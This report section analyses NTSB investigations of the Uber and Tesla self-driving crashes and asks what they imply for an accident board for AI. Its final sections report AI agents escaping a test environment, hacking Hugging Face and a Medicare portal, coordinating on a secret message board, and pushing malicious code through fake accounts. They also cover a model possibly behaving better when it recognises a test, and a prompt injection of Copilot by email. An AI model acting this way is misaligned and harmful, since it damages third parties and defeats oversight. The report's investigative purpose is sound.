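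### Why did Uber's software never label Herzberg a pedestrian?

At Tempe, the investigators explained very well what the software did after each label, including how it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions and how it assigned goals. For example, it gave an object labelled "other" no goal and ignored the object unless it was directly in the car's path.

The NTSB explained the labels themselves in a single clause of its final report, writing that "object identification is a challenging task" for any automated driving system. That is true, but it also applies to a system that would have recognised the pedestrian, so it does not explain why this one failed to.

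The docket contains a more detailed account, the Vehicle Automation Report, by the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit, a senior technical adviser from Volvo and the board's Ensar Becic. They described how the software combined lidar, radar and cameras to classify objects, giving some tracking methods priority over others and favouring recent observations. They did not publish the order of priority or identify which parts of the software Uber had trained from data, though the classifier was presumably one of them.

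The cameras are the most puzzling omission. According to the NTSB, one main purpose of the forward camera was to help detect pedestrians, but the group's timeline attributes every label to radar or lidar. A reader cannot tell whether the cameras failed to detect Herzberg, or whether they recognised her and the software used the lidar's label instead.

Some explanations are easier to rule out. Uber had calibrated the sensors five days before the crash, and the system reported no fault. Such a system can't report a wrong label as a fault, because the software has no correct label to compare it with. Distance may have mattered at first, because the lidar first detected Herzberg from roughly 104 metres and the board gave its range only as "over 100 meters", so few laser pulses may have returned from her. But she was only about 52 metres away when the software first labelled her a bicycle, and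 it never corrected the label to "pedestrian".

At least three causes fit what remains, and each would call for a different repair:

- Uber may have trained the classifier on too few people pushing bicycles. More examples would probably help.
- The classifier may have treated the lack of a crosswalk as evidence against a pedestrian. That would make sense of the board's remark that the software failed to classify her because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. Uber would then have to change what information the classifier used, or how much weight it gave to location.
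- The rules for combining sensors may have overruled a correct answer. In that case the learned component was not at fault at all.

### What the investigators asked for

The investigators recorded the software version in the Tempe car, 2018.071.3p1, and established that Uber's other Volvos ran the same system. With a version number, an investigator can run the same software again if someone has kept a working copy, but can't tell from the number alone how the software was trained.

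The Vehicle Automation Report records no request for the training data or for tests of the classifier, such as how often it recognised pedestrians at night. It does list 37 earlier crashes and incidents, from September 2016 to March 2018, that involved Uber's test vehicles while they were driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's. Uber's vehicle hit something in only two. One hit a bent bollard, and the other hit a parked car after the operator had taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle.

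This record gives little information about the classifier. A car can mislabel pedestrians many times without hitting anyone, because most pedestrians keep out of its way and operators intervene.

Uber's recordings of earlier trips probably held better evidence, since its operators had regularly met people crossing away from crosswalks. Operators could also use their tablet to tag times when the software reacted wrongly to something it should have been able to handle. From these records, Uber could have counted how often the software had labelled such pedestrians correctly. A low rate would have suggested a general weakness that Uber could have found before the crash, while a high rate would have pointed to something unusual about Herzberg, such as the bicycle at her side.

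For Mountain View, Wagman names the firmware versions that Tesla released after the crash and describes their purpose, but gives no training data or test results for the version in use at the time. The Hydranet Vision System update was meant to help the car recognise worn markings, but it also changed how the car estimated depth and detected vehicles. Tesla's list of improvements suggests what it thought was weak, but the update changed too many things at once for readers to tell which weakness caused Huang's car to steer into the gore.

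### Uber runs the crash again

When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it had changed the software in several ways that bore on the crash:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed.
- It could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer waited for one second before emergency braking. Uber had shortened the delay in steps before removing it.
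- It would brake hard to soften a crash that it could not prevent, and could build up its braking four times as quickly.

Uber ran a simulation for investigators with its September 2018 software. The simulated car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and started to brake more than 4 seconds before it. On the night of the crash, 4.5 seconds before impact, the software had labelled her "other" and expected her to stay still.

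The new braking rules cannot explain the result, because the old software could also have stopped the car comfortably if it had recognised the danger four seconds before impact. At that point, the car was about 80 metres away and travelling at about 20 metres per second. To stop in that distance, it needed a steady deceleration of 20² ÷ (2 × 80), or 2.5 m/s². Uber's original limit was 7 m/s², so the old software could have braked that hard without reaching the emergency rules.

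The new rules for predicting paths explain only part of the improvement. Keeping old positions helps the software work out where an object is going, and the new goal helps once it has identified a pedestrian. As Uber described them, neither change would make the classifier label an object a pedestrian in the first place. The board wrote in its analysis that Uber had modified how the system "classifies and tracks" objects, but the details it gave concern tracking. The docket report mentions "other changes" in the September software without listing them. Nobody therefore explained the first improvement that mattered, a correct label at 88 metres.

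It is also unclear what Uber simulated. The docket report by Becic's group describes a simulation "of the sensor data from the crash", which suggests that Uber ran the new software on the original recording. The board's final report describes a simulation of the circumstances, including the surroundings and Herzberg's known positions, which could mean an artificial scene. The difference matters because a classifier may recognise a clean computer model of a person more easily than the irregular laser reflections that the real sensors recorded.

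Uber reported a single outcome, whereas Volvo simulated its own braking system on 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Uber also told investigators that removing the delay had not increased false alarms. But it had tested this on the road at no more than 25 mph, and the car that hit Herzberg had been travelling at up to 45 mph. The board was fairly careful with this evidence, concluding only that some of the changes "could have directly affected the outcome".

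### What an independent test would need

An independent investigator would first need the original sensor recording, a working copy of the crash software and a computer that could run it. These would have to come under the board's control soon after the crash, before routine updates replaced them. The investigator could then proceed in steps:

1. Run the crash software on the recording and check that it produces the same labels as it did on the road. If it does not, the simulation is not a reliable guide to anything else.
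2. Add one change at a time. A run that only kept the old positions would show whether discarding them was decisive, which the board's timeline cannot settle.
3. Run the old and new software on many other recordings of people with bicycles, including some that Uber had not used for training or testing. This would show whether Uber had repaired a general weakness or only this case.
4. Run both on ordinary traffic and count false alarms, since software that brakes for everything would also have stopped for Herzberg.

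A replay is accurate only until the simulated car brakes. After that, it is no longer where the real car was, so the recording no longer matches what its sensors would detect, and the investigator needs an artificial scene. This would not have affected the main question at Tempe, because the label and the prediction both came before the braking.

None of these steps requires understanding the network's inner workings, but they do require a company to hand over software it regards as a trade secret or let an outsider supervise the tests on the company's machines. The board's power to obtain evidence seems broad enough for it to try to get this access.

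### Readable steps in the middle

In the Tempe investigation, investigators could trace the error from the object's label to its predicted path and the braking plan, and find where useful information was lost. They could do this because Uber had divided the driving task into stages, and engineers could read the data that passed between them.

The logs from the 2016 and 2018 Tesla crashes had fewer readable steps, but they included some, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead or the lane line that Autosteer was following. The Waymo car that passed a school bus in January 2026 left an even clearer record, because it had sent a question in English to a remote assistant.

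Newer driving software may have no such stages. In an end-to-end system, one network takes in camera images and produces the steering and speed, or a path for the car to follow. Tesla said version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which it released widely in 2024, used a single network of this kind on city streets. It said the network, trained on millions of video clips, had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code.

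If such a car had hit Herzberg, investigators might have had the video, the speed and the steering, but no list of the labels the software gave her. They could not have found that the software discarded her earlier positions, because it would have had no written rule for discarding them. The car might have failed to brake because it did not detect her, misjudged her path or had learned that pedestrians usually stop, and the recorded data could be the same in all three cases.

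The Katy crash of June 2026 has not yet forced the board to face this problem, because accelerator pedal data was enough to show that the driver had overridden the software. If the board finds that the software was still steering, it will also have to ask why the neural network kept the car going straight where the street ended.

End-to-end software has an advantage, however. The clearest errors investigators found at Tempe were in rules people had written. A network trained on whole journeys might have learned to use Herzberg's movement across the road, which Uber's engineers had programmed their software to discard. Readable stages make mistakes easier to find, but engineers can also lose important information at each one.

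### Getting an explanation from a network

Researchers have proposed several ways to investigate such systems, some of them quite old. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017), Bojarski and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA studied a network that turned camera images into steering. They identified the parts of an image that seemed to influence its output most, such as lane markings and parked cars, and tested this explanation by shifting only those parts sideways. The steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much less when they shifted only the background.

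An investigator could do the same with a crash. At Tempe, this would have meant removing the bicycle from the recording, giving Herzberg a lighter coat or adding a crosswalk under her feet, and rerunning the software after each change. If the label changed to "pedestrian" only when the bicycle was removed, the bicycle would be the likely cause of the wrong label. The 2024 proposal for "what-if" tests of driving software, which uses Tempe as its example, applies similar reasoning to whole components. However, editing can introduce flaws into the scene, and the network may respond to those instead.

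More detailed logs would make learned software easier to explain. A classifier usually calculates a score for every possible label, but the published Tempe timeline gives only the label with the highest score. The other scores would have shown whether "pedestrian" ever came close. End-to-end networks can also produce readable information. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said in October 2025 that Tesla's network could output such things as the objects and free space around the car, and that the company used a learned simulator to try new models on past problems. But a network may correctly display a pedestrian on one output while the part that controls the brakes doesn't use that information. To test whether it does, an investigator would have to alter the information inside the network and check whether the driving changed.

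Some developers now train driving models to give reasons in words. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that writes a short causal explanation before it plans a path. Further training improved the agreement between its reasons and its actions by 37 percent, so the two had not always matched. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in questions to language models and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. A car's written reason for not braking would be a useful lead, but investigators should check it against other records, as they did with Rafaela Vasquez's account of her phone.

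Interpretability research tries to trace the computation inside a network directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, followed chains of internal features in a language model from the question to the answer and tested them by switching features on or off. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An accident board cannot choose to investigate only the crashes it can explain. For now, replay and controlled changes to the input suit its work better, because they can produce a useful answer even when the network's internal computation remains unexplained.

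### Does the board need to know?

The board was arguably right to stop where it did. It found that the danger from an unfinished system's limitations depends on the safeguards around it. Any classifier will sometimes be wrong, and the next mistake will probably involve something other than a person pushing a bicycle. A second operator or Volvo's own braking system could have helped with many such mistakes, whatever caused them. Retraining a network can also immediately make an explanation of it out of date, but advice to keep an independent brake switched on would still apply.

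As part of its response to the Mountain View crash, Tesla added a safeguard of this type in a later update. The feature, called Driveable Space, used the camera to judge where the clear road ended. Near that boundary, the car would sound a chime and brake as hard as it could. Tesla meant this mainly to warn the driver and reduce the force of a crash. The feature only had to recognise that the car could not drive through whatever was there, without identifying it as a crash attenuator. Tesla could build it without knowing exactly why Autosteer had followed the wrong lines.

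This argument is convincing for the recommendations the board made after Tempe. Even if the board had known the cause within the learned software, it would still have advised developers to plan for inattentive operators and Arizona to review those plans.

The argument is weaker when someone has to judge whether a backup will work, because a backup helps only if it does not fail in the same situations as the main system. Many backups also depend on learned components. If Uber's classifier failed because the bicycle hid the shape of Herzberg's body, another camera or lidar system might have the same difficulty. If it failed because of a rule about crosswalks that only Uber used, Volvo's system would be a much better safeguard. Volvo's simulation could not settle this, because it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

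The cause also matters when a company says it has fixed the problem. Uber's new software recognised Herzberg in a simulation, but nobody outside the company could tell whether it would recognise another person with a bicycle, a wheelchair or a shopping trolley. The board could reasonably leave that question open because the car had two operators and drove a one-mile loop at 25 mph. A driverless taxi has no operator to catch the mistake, so a regulator deciding whether it may return to the road needs at least to compare the old and new software on cases the company did not choose.

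## What do the cases show about a similar board for other AI systems?

Calls for an accident board for AI grew in the summer of 2026, after AI agents broke into real computer systems. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. In July, agents being tested by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* calls this the most prominent of several recent incidents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. In September, Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported that experts wanted a new federal agency to investigate such breakouts.

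### The case for a board

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Two of its researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying the Hugging Face break-in. The Decoder, a news site, lists the access that METR thinks investigators need for a thorough job:

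- They should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations.
- They need complete transcripts or the original test environments to reconstruct what happened.
- They should be able to interview staff.
- They should be able to run automated searches of the training data, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred during training.

For deeper inquiries, METR would add experiments that remove part of the training data and check whether the behaviour changes. Such experiments go well beyond what the NTSB is known to have requested in the Tempe investigation.

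*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a government agency with more power than the NTSB. The agency would analyse the root causes of an incident and could then order AI companies to improve their security and safety procedures. It would mainly test systems from the outside, because current tools cannot reliably show why a model produced a particular output, but it would have some access to the internals to speed up those tests.

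The crashes support proposals for a similar AI board mainly by showing that an outside body will publish findings a company may leave out. The NTSB reported that Uber had failed to enforce its own phone policy, whereas Tesla's early statements about the Mountain View crash did not mention that Autosteer had turned the car towards the barrier. Companies do sometimes publish damaging findings about themselves, but Cruise did so only after California had suspended its permits. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, expect a similar problem with AI developers, which hold the records that could identify a cause but have "poor incentives to share some of their findings externally".

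Ezell and colleagues also show how little an outsider can establish without those records. In 2025, researchers reported that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data. Public information shows that Copilot's filters missed the hidden instructions in the email, but not whether the model mistook those instructions for the user's request or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two explanations might call for different repairs. Public databases of AI incidents have the same weakness because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. They might group two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle together, even if the vehicle braked unexpectedly in one and misidentified a stop sign in the other.

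### The case against

The NTSB's record also gives some support to scepticism about an AI board. Tesla and NHTSA left some of the NTSB's main recommendations on automated driving unheeded for years. Its advice can also go unheeded in aviation, an established field with a powerful regulator and the one the NTSB knows best. In February 2026, the NTSB (2026) told two House committees that a bill written after the previous year's midair collision near Washington would not implement many of its recommendations, including one to require a collision-warning technology called ADS-B In. An AI board's advice would probably have less effect without a similarly powerful regulator.

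The other main objection is that the NTSB relies on company data, and a board for other AI systems could have to rely on it even more. The developer of a commercial model usually holds the model, the training data and most of the logs, and an investigator may have no independent source like the Volvo control modules in the Tempe crash.

Both objections are reasons to give an AI board stronger powers, as the 2025 proposal would, but those powers would have drawbacks. Uber opened its headquarters to investigators who could not order it to do anything. Its engineers might have said less to an agency that could use their answers to halt the tests. An agency that orders changes may also have to investigate a later incident in which those changes failed, and so judge its own decision. Congress made the NTSB independent to avoid much the same conflict.

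### Which conditions carry over?

The crash investigations had five advantages, and AI investigators will have only some of them:

| Condition | In the three crashes | For language models and agents |
|---|---|---|
| A definite event | A collision at a known time and place | Often for agents, seldom for chatbots |
| A physical wreck | The cars, the road and the barrier | No, but investigators can rerun a saved model |
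| Time-stamped logs | Yes, though mostly only the companies could decode them | Yes, and often fuller, if the company keeps them |
| Legal authority | Subpoenas and control over the evidence | Mostly duties to report |
| A regulator able to act | NHTSA, which can force a recall | Depends on the country, and often weaker |

Much of the harm that chatbots might do doesn't happen at one particular time and place, as an agent's break-in to a computer does. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model overly flattering. The company later suspected that the cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, as Ezell and colleagues recount. A board would have to study a pattern across a huge number of conversations, few of which would look like an accident on their own. NHTSA's method of starting from many complaints suits such a problem better than the NTSB's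 reconstruction of a single crash.

Even a definite event can go unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. The search missed a fourth, from January 2026, because it did not cover all the relevant transcripts. Anthropic found that one in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside organisation, which is a small piece of evidence that outside scrutiny helps. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

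The wreck gave the NTSB evidence that the manufacturer could not alter. At Mountain View, investigators could see without Tesla's help that the crash attenuator had collapsed before the car hit it. If an AI agent breaks into a computer, the nearest equivalent to the wreck is that computer, which belongs to someone else and may have its own records.

A crash can destroy a car's data, but a developer can keep an exact copy of an AI model, and investigators can put that copy in the same situation hundreds of times. They need the same version, settings and surrounding software to do this, so Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep records of every change and give investigators secure access, on the company's premises if necessary.

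An agent's log can contain its instructions, the web pages it read, every action it took and its written reasoning, whereas Brown's Tesla recorded nothing about the trailer it hit. But AI companies delete logs on a schedule. In 2025, according to the same paper, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing. Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer may keep no log.

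Legal authority is the condition most clearly missing in the United States. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* describes a mandate that covers only transport, so the board has no basis for investigating an AI agent that breaks into a server. California, New York and Illinois require leading AI developers to report certain incidents, but LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that these laws do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developers must keep.

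European law goes further. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the European Commission's AI Office. A draft of the EU's code of practice committed developers to giving the authorities a root-cause analysis, but the developers would still write it themselves.

After the Hugging Face break-in, Congressman Greg Casar asked OpenAI for the logs. In a follow-up letter, he complained that the company had not released them and had instead pointed him to its own publications and to the assessments by METR and Redwood. Faced with such a refusal, the NTSB could have issued a subpoena.

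The three state laws give regulators much weaker tools than a recall. They provide for incident reports, published safety frameworks and, in Illinois, annual independent audits. Changing a model that runs on the developer's own servers is technically easier than recalling two million cars, so the harder part is deciding who may order the change. But once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall every copy.

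### The Australian Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

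The event had an exact time and place, but the Australian government did not learn of it for almost three months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" | 54 |
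| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of an inbox for security tip-offs | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |

The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

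A legal duty to report incidents promptly could have eliminated most of the 29-day delay between OpenAI's internal record and its email. It would not have helped during the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently did not know about the incident either. If a customer's agent had done the same thing under a 30-day retention policy, the company might have deleted the log before anyone looked for it.

Several bodies examined the breach, but each saw only part of it. OpenAI reviewed what its agent had done, the agency's security staff examined the portal, and the government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. The agency could confirm for itself that the weakness existed, but OpenAI based its statement that it had found no evidence of the agent accessing patient-level records on its own review. OpenAI offered to provide supporting evidence, so at that stage the Australians depended on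 its cooperation, much as the NTSB had depended on Tesla's. They may have been able to check OpenAI's account against the portal's records, if those still existed 83 days later.

On 23 November, after a request from a senator, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. They give a good record of the official response, including who knew about the breach and when. But explaining why an agent with a research task resorted to hacking would require the sort of access to the model that METR has asked for. Australia's government now plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

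### The UK cybersecurity test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had much better access when one of its own tests went wrong. In July 2026 it found that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people uninvolved in the tests. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that this caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards.

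AISI published an incident report on 4 August and a study of the model's behaviour on 23 October, the same day Anthropic released its own assessment. The whole process took about three months, compared with at least 16 months for each of the NTSB's three investigations.

AISI could work quickly partly because it already had the records of its own test and could run the model again. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies. In its Tempe investigation, the NTSB had no comparable test of other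 developers' software.

The investigation was less independent than the NTSB's. AISI had designed the test and connected it to the internet, so it was investigating its own accident, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in how the public saw its model. AISI did accept that a test environment must prevent harm regardless of how the model behaves, and it no longer enables internet access by default. Publishing two reports on the same day also let readers compare accounts from organisations with different interests.

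AISI's access also seems to depend on the developer's consent. In September 2026 Anthropic released its next model, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the institute. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The timing alone does not show that the July incident was the reason.

AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested but disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. More replays may not settle this, because a model may recognise those as tests too. When NHTSA drove a Tesla at a dummy vehicle on a track, investigators did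 not have to consider whether the car behaved well because it recognised the test. METR's proposed searches of the training data and retraining experiments might help to separate the two explanations, but an outside investigator would need the developer's help or a legal right to its data to carry them out.
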